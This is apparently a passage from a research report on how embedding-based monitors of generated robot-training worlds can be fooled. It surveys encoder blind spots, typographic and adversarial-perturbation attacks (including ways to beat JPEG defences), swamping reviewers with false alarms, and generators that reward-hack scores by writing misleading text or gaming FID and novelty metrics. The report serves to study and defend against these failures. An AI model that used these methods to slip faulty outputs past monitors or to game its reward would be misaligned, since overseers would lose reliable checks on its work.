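They chose 150 pairs of images, found the differences in each pair by eye, and wrote simple questions about them, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both images, so guessing would score 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Of the vision-language models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini beat 25%, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people.

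The researchers then used GPT-4 to sort the differences into nine patterns and built a second test, for encoders alone. This is the 135-pair test on which un2CLIP improved CLIP's score.

The table shows how many pairs three encoders got right. DFN ViT-H/14 had the highest total of the ten encoders in the 2024 study. The last encoder is a version of SigLIP with extra training to preserve detail. Like CLIP, SigLIP learns from captions. This version tied for the highest total in *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026). The household robot examples apply results from photographs to generated worlds, which is an inference.

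| What differs | CLIP ViT-L/14 | DFN (2024) | Improved SigLIP (2026) | How it could alter a robot's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | A door opens toward the robot instead of away from it |
| Presence of a specific feature | 2 | 4 | 4 | A cupboard has no handle |
| State and condition | 3 | 11 | 8 | A drawer is already open |
| Quantity and count | 3 | 4 | 6 | The table has three plates, but the task calls for four |
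| Position and relation | 2 | 4 | 3 | The cup is behind the kettle, not in front of it |
| Color and appearance | 8 | 10 | 11 | The stove's warning light is red instead of green |
| Structure and physical characteristics | 3 | 7 | 7 | A shelf has a gap that a cup would fall through |
| Text | 1 | 2 | 4 | A door sign reads "pull" instead of "push" |
| Viewpoint and perspective | 2 | 8 | 9 | The robot's camera is at knee height instead of eye height |
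| All 135 pairs | 26 | 53 | 56 | |

Guessing would get about 34 pairs right, so CLIP did worse than chance. An encoder that gives both images almost the same embedding tends to match both to the same caption, so it fails the pair. The test is partly circular for CLIP ViT-L/14, because the researchers started from pairs that this encoder confuses. They didn't use the other two encoders to select pairs, so those encoders' scores are better evidence of a general weakness. The highest total rose by only three pairs between the two studies.

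The scores in individual rows are less reliable than the totals. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting rows individually, since one pair changes a row's score by 6.67 percentage points. In *Revisiting Visual Representation Enhancement of VLMs via Kernel Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2026), CLIP ViT-L/14 scored one pair higher or lower than in the table on four of the nine patterns.

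Using a larger encoder does not by itself solve the problem. The largest encoder in the 2024 study, with 5 billion parameters, got 45 pairs right, while a SigLIP model with fewer than 1 billion got 51. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) found that larger encoders or more web data improved the ability to tell fine details apart only to a limited extent.

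Most of these differences do harm only when the scene doesn't match the task instructions. If a robot is instructed to set four places in a kitchen with three plates, it practises a task it cannot complete or, if the scoring code has the same error, learns that three places are enough. A monitor that embeds only frames cannot check for this mismatch.

Crowded rooms may be especially hard for CLIP. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) found that the more objects a photograph contains, the farther its embedding lies from the text embedding of any one object's name. Beyond six to eight objects, the names match the photograph about as poorly as they match random noise. Most kitchens contain more than eight objects, so an operator could not rely on CLIP to detect a particular object in one, although the embedding may still shift when an object disappears.

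Synthetic scenes are closer to many generated worlds than photographs are. In the simple scenes of *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026), CLIP mostly confused a few pairs of similar shapes, especially pentagons and hexagons. Such errors would matter for a robot sorting blocks by shape, but hardly at all for one fetching cups.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, made similar pairs on purpose. Annotators took 800 images from tests of mathematical and expert reasoning, including charts and geometry diagrams, and used an image editor to change details so that the correct answer changed. The CLIP similarity within pairs averaged 0.95. Yet the open vision-language model Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when given one image of a pair on its own, so the details were visible. The similarity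 is hard to interpret without a baseline, because two unrelated diagrams on white backgrounds might also score high. Still, a monitor that accepts anything within a cosine distance of about 0.05 from a reviewed image would accept many of the edited copies.

Averaging embeddings over a rollout shrinks such gaps sharply, because cosine distance grows with the square of a small shift. Suppose a change to a drawer lowers the cosine similarity between two houses to 0.95 in 60 of 600 frames. If the frames within each rollout resemble one another, the cosine distance between the averaged embeddings is only about 0.0005, a hundredth of the 0.05 distance between each pair of affected frames.

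Current vision-language models have trouble with some of these differences. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 27.5% on counting and 60.0% on states and attributes. Scores depend heavily on how hard the pictures are. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 10.7% on counting in *HumanSightBench*, but *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) reports 62.4% for the same model on another test. These models generally don't rely on a single embedding, so their trouble with counting suggests that compressing a picture into one is only part of the problem.

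### Words in the picture

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, March 2021) first reported typographic attacks. It found that individual units in CLIP respond to an idea whether it appears as an object or as text. One unit responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Dollar signs on a photograph of a poodle made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank, and a handwritten label made it classify an apple as an iPod. When Goh and colleagues wrote "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. CLIP makes fewer such mistakes when the candidate captions describe the picture more fully, so the embedding probably still contains some information about the object.

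CLIP learned to read text in images as an unintended result of its training. Captions on the web often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as the name on a product's packaging, so recognizing those words is an easy way to match a picture with its caption. Training therefore favors an image encoder that places an image of the written word "iPod" close to the caption "iPod", where it should also place pictures of iPods.

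*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested 99 encoders on 1,162 photographs of objects next to sticky notes with the name of something else. Each encoder had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note, so guessing would score 50%. Handwritten words lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, compared with the same photographs with the writing covered up. Digital lettering, which is closer to what a game engine would draw, lowered it by 36 points.

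CLIP ViT-L/14 did much worse than average. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 40% with handwriting and 27% with digital lettering, so it usually chose the written word over the object.

The training data made a large difference. Westerhoff and colleagues compared encoders with the same architecture. One trained on a large pool of web images scored 88.7% on the photographs with handwriting. Another, trained only on the images in that pool that CLIP ViT-L/14 matched closely to their captions, scored 71.2%. A filter like this probably favors pictures that contain the words of their captions, which would give the new encoder more training in reading text. The selected data also differed in amount, so the comparison does not fully isolate the filter's effect. But it suggests that an embedding-based filter can pass its own weakness on to a model trained on what it accepts, even if nobody intends it.

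In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) studied how the same weakness affects a simulated household robot that has to find an object, pick it up and deliver it. The robot's own object detector does not respond to writing, so the researchers added CLIP to make the final identification. CLIP compared a cropped picture of each detected object with the target's name, and an object was identified as the target if the similarity was above 0.28. In a sample of episodes without stickers, targets scored 0.28 to 0.30 and other objects 0.17 to 0.25. The researchers then placed a sticker with the target's name closer to the robot's starting point than the real target.

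Even without stickers, the robot completed the task in only 10 of 1,199 episodes and failed only at the final placement in another 49. In those 59 episodes, adding the stickers made it pick up the wrong object 40 times (67.8%). It took the sticker itself 37 times and a knife in front of the sticker three times. The robot also stored each identification in a map of the house, so in several episodes it explored elsewhere and then came back for the sticker. These figures apply to a version of the robot that relies on CLIP, as some other robots do. The writing on the stickers would not have affected the original version.

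A monitor and a robot that both use CLIP could make the same mistake. If a generator puts a sign reading "cup" where a cup should be, the monitor may place the scene near kitchens with cups, and the robot may fetch the sign. But the sticky-note and robot experiments compared pictures with text, so they don't show how far writing would move a picture's embedding toward those of the reference pictures a monitor compares it with.

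### Small computed changes

Someone who can set individual pixel values does not need words. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, started from a photograph $x$ and searched for a small change $\delta$ that moves its embedding close to a chosen target $t$:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;1-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big)$$

In the experiments, $t$ was the text embedding of a randomly chosen false label. To hide a faulty house, an attacker would use the embedding of a reviewed house instead.

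The attack targeted ImageBind and AudioCLIP, two encoders that build on CLIP and also handle sound. In ImageBind, a photograph and its true label have an average cosine similarity of about 0.29. Changing pixel values by at most one brightness step out of 255 raised the similarity to a false label to 0.57, and the false label became the best match for 93% of the photographs. With changes of up to 16 steps, the similarity reached 0.96 and the false label was the best match for 100%. For AudioCLIP, the corresponding rates were 90% and 100%.

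Attacks can also work without gradients, by trying changes to a photograph and keeping those that improve a score. This method succeeded for 98% of photographs on ImageBind, after an average of about 19,000 queries each. On Titan, a commercial Amazon encoder whose workings are secret, it succeeded for 42% when it started from changes computed on open encoders. The queries cost about a dollar per photograph.

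CLIP encoders come in two main architectures, transformers and ResNets. Changes computed for one encoder worked on others with the same architecture 88% to 100% of the time, but on those with the other architecture only 0% to 1% of the time. When the researchers computed each change against both a transformer and a ResNet, it worked on ImageBind 100% of the time and on AudioCLIP 90% of the time, though they had used neither to compute it. The AudioCLIP figures come from a partly trained version that was still close to CLIP, and the changes did not work on the finished encoder.

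Simple countermeasures worked until the attack took them into account. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 5% for ImageBind and 27% for AudioCLIP. Once the attack's search included an approximation of JPEG compression, it succeeded on 88% of compressed photographs for ImageBind and 94% for AudioCLIP.

Another possible check compares each picture with slightly blurred, shifted or recolored copies of itself. In ImageBind, ordinary photographs had an average similarity of 0.88 to their copies, while attacked ones averaged 0.37. Attacks designed to survive JPEG compression averaged 0.78, and their scores overlapped with those of ordinary photographs.

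### The two directions of failure

An encoder can give different worlds the same embedding, which can directly hide one of them from the monitor. If kitchens with three and four plates have the same embedding, the monitor passes both or neither. An encoder can also give the same world different embeddings, which doesn't directly hide a world but can cause a false alarm, for example when a harmless change of lighting moves an acceptable kitchen far from the reference set.

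Similar failures occur among ordinary images. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) found that in SigLIP and its successor SigLIP 2, many pairs of images from the same class are less similar than some pairs from different classes, so two cats can be farther apart than a cat and a dog. The paper considers this desirable in a general-purpose encoder, since pictures of cats also differ in many other ways. But it means a monitor can't use a single distance to separate ordinary variety from differences that matter.

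*Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* (Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley, 2023) reports attacks that caused both failures in a detector of unusual images. The detector used CLIP to compare pictures with the names of familiar classes, such as breeds of pet, and its threshold let 95% of ordinary pet photographs through. Images optimized from random noise to resemble a breed in CLIP's embedding space all passed, though none looked like a natural photograph. On a CLIP model that was not used in the optimization, 69% passed. Changing real pet photographs by up to 16 brightness steps made the detector reject 98.7% of them.

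Changes computed with two CLIP models also caused false alarms in detectors based on DINOv2, a very different encoder. These detectors rejected 48% to 79% of the pet photographs, depending on the type of detector. The changes carried over more widely than those of Zhang, Jha and colleagues, perhaps because pushing an embedding away from its starting point is easier than moving it to a chosen place.

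False alarms can hide faulty worlds by using up reviewers' time. If reviewers can inspect 100 houses and the monitor flags 100, they will see every faulty house it flagged. If 1,000 harmless houses also trigger the alarm and reviewers choose at random, each flagged faulty house has only about a 9% chance of being inspected.

Excess sensitivity can also help an attacker cause the first failure. A house full of broken furniture may start with an unusual embedding. A change too small for a person to notice could then move that embedding next to the embedding of a house with intact furniture, so that the monitor could no longer distinguish the two.

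### What a generator could plausibly produce

A generator can easily get counts, directions, states and positions wrong by accident, without any information about the monitor. A language model writing a scene file can leave out a plate, and a learned simulator can lose track of an object. Selecting houses by the monitor's score would do little to remove these errors, because they barely change the embedding.

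Adding misleading words takes a little more work. A generator that writes code can label an object in a few lines, so selection could find words that mislead the monitor by trial and error. An operator could not simply reject every house with writing in it, since real houses contain labels, books and signs.

Adversarial perturbations are much less likely to arise by chance. Inkawhich and colleagues found that random noise of the same strength had very little effect compared with the perturbations they computed. Even if a learned simulator trained on the encoder's gradients, the perturbations would have to work across many frames as the robot moves.

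In a program-written world, the generator controls textures, but the final pixels also depend on lighting, distance and camera angle. Textures can still fool a model. Iranmanesh and Liu cite Tex3D, an attack that optimized textures on 3D objects to make robot-control models fail, with failure rates of up to 96.7%. A language model that learns only whether each house passed is far more likely to find a wrong number of plates by chance than a texture like that.

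## Whether generators find blind spots without being told to

A generator can put the wrong number of plates on a table by chance, but chance alone would not make such errors much more common. The monitor's blind spots are a bigger problem if ordinary training steers the generator toward them. If only a deliberate attacker can find them, a developer who trusts everyone with access to the generator has much less to worry about.

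Most of the evidence comes from image generators, because developers often train them on a score and anyone can look at the results.

### Training a diffusion model on a reward

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it over several dozen steps. It is originally trained to produce pictures like those in its training data. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO, which trains the model to raise a score instead.

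DDPO treats the steps as a series of choices. At step $t$, the model receives the prompt $c$ and the noisy picture $x_t$, and draws a slightly cleaner picture $x_{t-1}$ from a probability distribution $p_\theta$ that depends on its weights $\theta$. Only the finished picture $x_0$ earns a reward $r(x_0,c)$. Training then moves the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big]$$

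which makes the choices behind high-scoring pictures more likely. The researchers also adjusted each reward for the average on its prompt, so a picture counts as good only if it beats others made from the same prompt.

The reward enters this formula as a plain number, so DDPO needs no gradient from whatever computes the score. A similar method would therefore work for a generator that writes houses as code for a game engine.

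Black and colleagues trained an image generator with a reward for matching its prompts. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each picture, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write something like the number into the picture. One example has "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. LLaVA based its count on the writing, so a picture could earn a high reward with the wrong number of animals.

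This typographic attack emerged from training on a score, without anyone asking for it. The researchers prompted the generator for animals and wanted the right number of them. In the attacks with apples and sticky notes, a person had chosen the misleading word.

Trial and error could explain the lettering. Stable Diffusion, the generator in this experiment, sometimes puts letter-like marks in its pictures. If marks that vaguely resembled "six" led to a slightly better description from LLaVA, DDPO would make them more common, and the most legible ones would score highest in the next round. A few letters are also easier to produce than exactly six turtles, because they require control over only a strip of the picture. Black and colleagues did not check whether training went this way, but the bad spelling is consistent with a search scored only through LLaVA's output.

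They also did not report how often the generator did this, and LLaVA is now an old model. The same kind of reward worked much better for prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". The original generator had never managed that prompt, but after training its pictures matched such prompts much more closely. Whether training exploits a gap may therefore depend on how hard it is to do the task as intended.

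Even in the successful runs, nearly all the pictures became more like cartoons, although Black and colleagues had not rewarded that style directly. They suggest that the original training data may have shown animals doing everyday human activities mostly in cartoons, or that LLaVA may recognize simple drawings more easily.

Another of their rewards, closer to an embedding-based monitor, predicted how beautiful people would find a picture from its CLIP embedding alone. Training on it turned natural-looking pictures into artistic drawings, probably because the people whose ratings trained the predictor gave their highest marks mostly to artworks. A monitor whose reference set is photographs would probably detect that change, since CLIP distinguishes drawings from photographs well. The problem with the turtle pictures is harder to detect because CLIP represents counts poorly.

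### Distorted objects under every reward

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared several kinds of reward. They trained Janus-Pro, an open image generator, separately on three scores:

- HPS, a version of CLIP tuned to predict which pictures people prefer
- GDino, an object detector that checks for the requested objects
- ORM, a vision-language model tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt

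A fourth run combined HPS and GDino. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, but the HPS results cover only the first 1,200 because the run's scores began to collapse soon afterward.

Each run mainly improved the score it trained on and closely related ones. Training on GDino or ORM lowered scores for beauty and human preference. Training on HPS raised the beauty score but made pictures match their prompts less well. HPS training also produced garish colors, while GDino and ORM training produced simple scenes built around one object.

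All four runs produced distorted objects, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether the rewards could detect such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair came from the same prompt, but only one had visible distortions. The table shows how often each score was higher for the clean picture. Ties count as half in the accuracy figures.

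| Score | How it works | Clean picture higher | Tie | Distorted picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | Network that rates image quality | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic Score | Small network that reads CLIP embeddings | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | Language model tuned to rate image quality | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | CLIP tuned on human preferences | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
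| ORM | Vision-language model that checks the prompt | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| GDino | Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | Vision-language model that rates quality and match | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | Image–text model tuned on human preferences | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | Vision-language model told to look for distortions | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

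Metrics with similar accuracies can fail in different ways. GDino gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs and favored the clean one in 78% of the rest. Training on GDino would therefore often have no effect on distortions such as a bent racket. MANIQA and Aesthetic Score favored the distorted picture more often than chance would explain, so training on either could make distortions more common. HPS performed close to chance.

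Aesthetic Score depends only on the CLIP embedding, but its low accuracy does not prove that the embedding leaves out distortions. The score comes from a small network trained to predict beauty, and another network might detect a bent racket from the same embedding.

Training may also have left existing distortions in place more often than it created new ones. Hong and colleagues tracked ArtifactReward during training and found that no reward raised it meaningfully, so the pictures did not become cleaner, but this does not show that they became worse. On an outside benchmark judged by GPT-4o, the smaller Janus-Pro model's realism score rose in every run, from 0.355 to between 0.410 and 0.481. The larger model started at 0.547 and fell to 0.475 with HPS and 0.517 with GDino, but rose to 0.580 with ORM. These results suggest that an imperfect reward can still improve a weak generator, while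 a stronger one gains less and is more likely to get worse.

With HPS and GDino combined, scores rose more steadily and the larger model's realism reached 0.570, but the garish colors and distorted objects remained, as one would expect if neither score reliably detects distortions. Adding ArtifactReward helped more, raising realism in every run, for example from 0.475 to 0.661 for the larger model trained on HPS. Hong and colleagues could build that reward with only about 200 labelled pictures because they already knew which fault to look for.

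### Newer generators and stronger rewards

Later generators still exploit rewards, sometimes with text again. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained FLUX.2, a 32-billion-parameter generator, on a preference score learned from about five million human votes. The score kept rising, but picture quality soon stopped improving and then declined. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) also reports that training on PickScore, the CLIP-based preference score, tends to lower image quality.

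Ban and colleagues got better results by adding two checklists, one for requested content and one for unwanted additions. They examined 205 failures of the best resulting model and found two recurring exploits. The generator added garbled text, such as strings of letters on a napkin, when the prompt called for no text. It also made photorealistic pictures when the prompt called for a storybook illustration. Like the turtles' caption, the letters on the napkin are unrequested writing that appeared under training on a score, though they don't spell out a false answer.

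The researchers built a detector for each exploit and used it as a veto. If $z$ is a picture's preference score relative to the average, and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise, the generator receives

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z,0)$$

The veto removes any above-average preference score from a picture with garbled text, and gives no bonus to pictures without it. This worked better than rewarding pictures for passing the detectors. With the veto, the trained model's pictures beat the original model's in 63.5% of comparisons judged by a language model, compared with 52.6% when passing was rewarded.

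The veto may suit embedding-based monitors too, because a generator cannot raise its score by making its worlds look ever more typical. Training would still favor faults that the monitor misses, since worlds with those faults keep their full reward. Vetoes also did not improve the overall result in this experiment. The model trained without them won 64.2% of its comparisons, and averaging the two models' weights raised that to 66.0%.

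In blind human votes, the averaged model scored 69 points higher than the original on a chess-style rating scale, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Ban and colleagues also trained a second generator, Ideogram 4, and saw no clear exploits in its best version, although they had to add a reward for legible text to protect its spelling. So reinforcement learning on imperfect scores can produce real gains, at least when developers inspect the failures and choose when to stop.

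### Simulators that predict video

Robot simulators that generate video are closer to world generators. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, trained such simulators on two general-purpose video rewards and found four kinds of failure in high-scoring clips: defects hidden behind blur, shadows or other objects; robots that barely moved; backgrounds that had lost detail; and motion that broke physical laws.

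The first kind matters most for a monitor. If a learned simulator blurred the picture whenever a robot touched a wall, neither an encoder nor a person could tell from the recording whether the wall had stopped the robot.

However, these runs are weak evidence that training caused the failures. The rewards mostly stayed within a narrow range and the clips improved little, so some of the failures may have come from the original simulators. Li and colleagues also report that both rewards gave positive scores to all 60 clips in which, according to automatic labels, the robot failed or the outcome could not be seen. But all 20 clips with real progress also got positive scores, so a positive score did not distinguish the two groups. The test does not show whether failures scored lower than successes, which is what affects this kind of training.

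The researchers' own checker first describes the clip without knowing the task, then compares the description with the task's requirements. It still gave positive scores to 48 of the 60 clips until the researchers added a rule that sets the score to zero when the robot fails or the outcome is not visible. With the rule, none of the clips received a positive score, but the researchers had used the same clips while developing the checker.

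*CoRe* (2026) reports a faster collapse in a video generator trained on a reward computed from the generator's compressed internal representation of each video. Within a few hundred updates, the generator was producing videos unlike any the reward model had learned to judge. The reward model gave these videos uniformly high scores while image quality fell. An outlier monitor would catch such videos only if its own encoder also gave them unusual embeddings.

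*WorldCompass* (2026) reports that training WorldPlay, an interactive world model, on two rewards together suppressed reward hacking. One reward was for following the user's movements and the other was for visual quality, and the trained model improved on both. Neither reward directly tests whether walls stop the user, so the model could still let users pass through them.

### Selecting images without changing the generator

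A score can also mislead when developers use it only to choose among finished outputs. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues lowered a generator's Fréchet distance without training it further or editing its images in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022).

The blind spot exploited here comes from how the encoder, InceptionV3, was trained. It learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, which include seat belts and bow ties but not people or faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues checked which parts of generated portraits most affected the Fréchet Inception Distance. These were often areas outside the face where InceptionV3 had detected an object such as a seat belt.

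In one experiment, researchers recorded the class to which InceptionV3 gave the highest probability for each of 50,000 real photographs. They then generated pictures, discarding any whose class already had enough, until both sets had the same number in every class. This lowered the Fréchet distance by about 10%.

A finer method lowered it much further. The researchers generated 250,000 pictures and gave each a weight $w_i$, which changed the mean of the generated embeddings $f_i$ to

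$$\mu_g(w)=\frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

and changed their covariance in a similar way. They adjusted the weights to make the Fréchet distance as small as possible, then drew 50,000 pictures with probabilities proportional to the weights. The table shows how much the distance fell with InceptionV3, which guided the selection, and with CLIP, which did not.

| Pictures | Matching classes, InceptionV3 | Matching classes, CLIP | Optimized weights, InceptionV3 | Optimized weights, CLIP |
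|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 11.3% | 0.7% | 66.4% | 4.3% |
| Cats | 10.7% | 1.2% | 63.0% | 10.7% |
| Cars | 8.5% | 0.3% | 62.7% | 5.4% |
| Places | 9.3% | 1.1% | 72.3% | 11.1% |
| Dogs | 8.4% | 2.1% | 42.2% | 4.9% |

The selected pictures did not look clearly better, though a real improvement of 60% would be obvious. Realistic and visibly flawed faces were about equally common among those with the largest weights and those with the smallest.

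Making classes as common in generated images as in real ones can take very little optimization pressure. Suppose InceptionV3 finds a seat belt in 10% of real portraits and 5% of generated ones. Discarding generated portraits without seat belts until the shares match applies about 0.02 nats of pressure. A developer of generated worlds might also discard houses until the mix of kitchens and bedrooms matches the reference set. The Fréchet distance would fall, but if faulty walls are equally common in all kinds of rooms, the share of faulty houses would stay the same.

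The selection made the score less informative without making the pictures worse. Selecting on a score does harm when a fault improves the score. For example, Ge and colleagues selected still clips, which lowered the clips' measured distance from real videos.

### Scores that never entered training

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also describe a generator, Projected FastGAN, whose Fréchet distance was misleadingly low even though its training did not use that distance. The generator was trained against a second network, which was trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. That second network used features from an encoder trained to classify ImageNet, as InceptionV3 was.

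On faces, Projected FastGAN reached about the same distance as the generator StyleGAN2, but its faces had many more distortions. An earlier study also found that people rated its pictures lower. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues conclude that information about ImageNet classes leaked from the second network into the generator, which then reproduced the features that InceptionV3 responds to. They still consider the distance reliable for tracking a single training run, but not for comparing generators built or trained in very different ways.

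This case is the closest to a monitor kept out of training. A developer could keep a CLIP-based monitor's scores secret but train the generator on PickScore, which is also a version of CLIP. The generator might then learn to score well on features that both encoders share, and the monitor could rate its houses as typical whether or not they are sound. Nobody has tested this with generated worlds.

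Generators can also find blind spots when told to look for them. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a model to write training data that would get past a safety screen, and found that such data can pass the screen and still cause misalignment.

In the reward experiments, by contrast, a generator needed only a score that rose as it moved into the blind spot. A monitor kept out of training provides no such score, but training on other goals can still change a generator's pictures, as it did when they drifted toward cartoons.

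Even if used as a reward, a monitor that only passes or fails each house would exert less pressure on the generator over time, as more houses passed. Methods like Ban and colleagues' compare outputs from the same prompt, 24 at a time in their experiments, so the monitor affects training only when some of the 24 pass and others fail. If 90% of houses pass, independently of one another, all 24 pass in about 8% of groups. If 99.9% pass, all 24 pass in about 98% of groups, and the monitor has almost no further effect. A preference score differs slightly from picture to picture, so it can keep affecting training for thousands of steps. The fading pressure would not undo what the generator had already learned, so a generator that had learned to pass houses with hidden faults would keep producing them.

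Researchers found the turtles' caption, the bent rackets and the garbled napkin by looking at pictures. A reviewer who looked at a few hundred generated houses would probably notice similar exploits, such as labels on the furniture.

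## Whether novelty and interestingness scores can be gamed

Some developers reward a generator for making worlds unlike its earlier ones, because an agent learns little from many similar kitchens. If they measure the difference with embeddings, they directly reward the generator for changing the encoder's output. The easiest way to score well may then be to change something that shifts the embedding but teaches the agent nothing.

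### From novelty search to learned spaces

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced novelty search in 2008. It ignores the goal of a search and keeps whatever differs most from earlier results, since a search that heads straight for a goal often gets stuck. Barthet, Liapis and Yannakakis (2022), in *Open-Ended Evolution for Minecraft Building Generation*, used it to design buildings. The novelty of a building $x$ is its average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbors:

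$$n(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert f(x)-f(x_i)\rVert$$

The neighbors $x_i$ come from the current population and an archive of earlier novel buildings. Without the archive, the search could return to an abandoned design and score it as new.

Early versions compared hand-chosen features. Barthet and colleagues instead let $f$ be a learned encoder, part of a network that compresses each building into 256 numbers and rebuilds it from them. They retrained it after each round of search, then checked whether buildings far apart in its space also differed block by block. The correlation was 0.84 when they trained the network on the archives, but only 0.35 when they trained it on the final buildings of every round. The second network rebuilt buildings more accurately, so an encoder can preserve detail well and still measure poorly how much two things differ.

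Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, applied the idea to CLIP. Their method, ASAL, searches for simulations in which simple rules keep producing new patterns. For a simulation with settings $\theta$, let $x_T$ be the picture at time $T$ and $f$ CLIP's image encoder. ASAL looks for

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_T\Big[\max_{T'<T}\big\langle f(x_T),f(x_{T'})\big\rangle\Big]$$

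At each moment, the inner maximum finds the earlier picture most similar to the current one. A simulation that freezes or repeats itself gets the worst possible score, while one that keeps moving into new parts of CLIP's space scores well.

Kumar and colleagues used CLIP to score all 262,144 rules in a family of grid simulations. Conway's Game of Life, which is known for its endless variety, ranked in the top 5%. This is encouraging, but the top 5% contains about 13,000 rules, so the score only narrows the search for interesting rules. When they chose a simulation using raw pixels instead of CLIP, its images soon settled into one part of CLIP's embedding space.

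These simple rules can produce only a limited range of pictures, which makes the score harder to game. The researchers left out neural cellular automata, whose rules are neural networks, because they suspected that such "overly expressive" systems might not produce meaningful structure. A world generator can produce a far wider range of pictures, so it probably has more ways to score well without producing anything interesting.

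### Tasks that only look new

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) compared embeddings with a language model for choosing what an agent should practice. The agent played Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Training favored tasks on which its success rate was changing, but many of those were trivial variants of tasks it already knew. So the researchers had GPT-3 judge which tasks would be interesting given what the agent could do, and cut the sampling weight of the boring ones to a thousandth.

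In the embedding version, a sentence encoder embedded each task description and an algorithm clustered the embeddings, putting outliers in clusters of their own. Once one task in a cluster counted as interesting, the others counted as boring.

Zhang and colleagues ran each version 10 times for 30 million steps in two settings. Both settings had 15 interesting tasks and 1,023 tasks that the agent could never complete. The first also had 90 repetitions, such as "collect 5 wood", and the two versions did not differ significantly there on any measure. The second setting added 105 combinations of two interesting tasks, and the embedding version did significantly worse on every measure at all four points of comparison. With GPT-3 as the judge, the agent learned 96 tasks in this setting, including 11 of the interesting ones, compared with 67 and 9 without a filter for boring tasks.

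The researchers' explanation is that sentence embeddings partly reflect grammar. "Collect coal" has the same form as "collect wood", so their embeddings may be close even though collecting coal is a new skill. "Collect wood and stone" is a longer, compound sentence, so its embedding may be farther away, but it adds little for an agent that can already collect both.

The task list was fixed, so nothing was being optimized against the score. A generator rewarded for the same distances could keep combining known tasks, since 15 tasks give 105 pairs and 455 triples. I am inferring that it would do so.

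Training on embedding distance has produced false novelty, meaning a high novelty score without useful variety. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to recommend cities, rewarding it for answers whose embeddings were far apart on average. Two cities came to dominate its recommendations. Repeating two answers can score higher than giving ten different ones. Ten answers split evenly between two opposite embeddings have an average cosine distance of 1.11, compared with 1 for ten answers whose embeddings are all at right angles to one another.

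Chen and colleagues' own method instead uses the determinant of the matrix of similarities between answers:

$$\operatorname{Div}(y_1,\dots,y_k)=\det L,\qquad L_{ij}=f(y_i)\cdot f(y_j)$$

For embeddings of length 1, the determinant is 0 for the two opposite groups and 1 for ten answers at right angles to each other. Using the determinant gave the most varied recommendations of the methods compared.

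A better formula cannot fix an encoder that treats meaningless content as new. In another experiment, the reward for quality checked only the final answer, and the model learned to add random text after the correct answer, which changed the embedding. The model also exploited a fix based on similarity to the prompt, so Chen and colleagues scored quality with a reward model.

Other methods reward diversity only when quality is high. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives a language model no credit for diversity unless its response passes a quality threshold, and it also penalizes excessive length. *GARDO* (2025) increases an image generator's reward for high-quality images that are isolated in an encoder's embedding space, so a low-quality image should earn no extra reward for being unusual. These methods help only if the quality score detects the problem, and a score based on rendered frames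 would miss a wall that has no collision shape.

The table lists ways to score high without useful variety.

| Method | Example in a generated house | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Joining known tasks | "Fetch the cup and open the door" | Zhang and colleagues observed the scoring error; its use by a generator is inferred |
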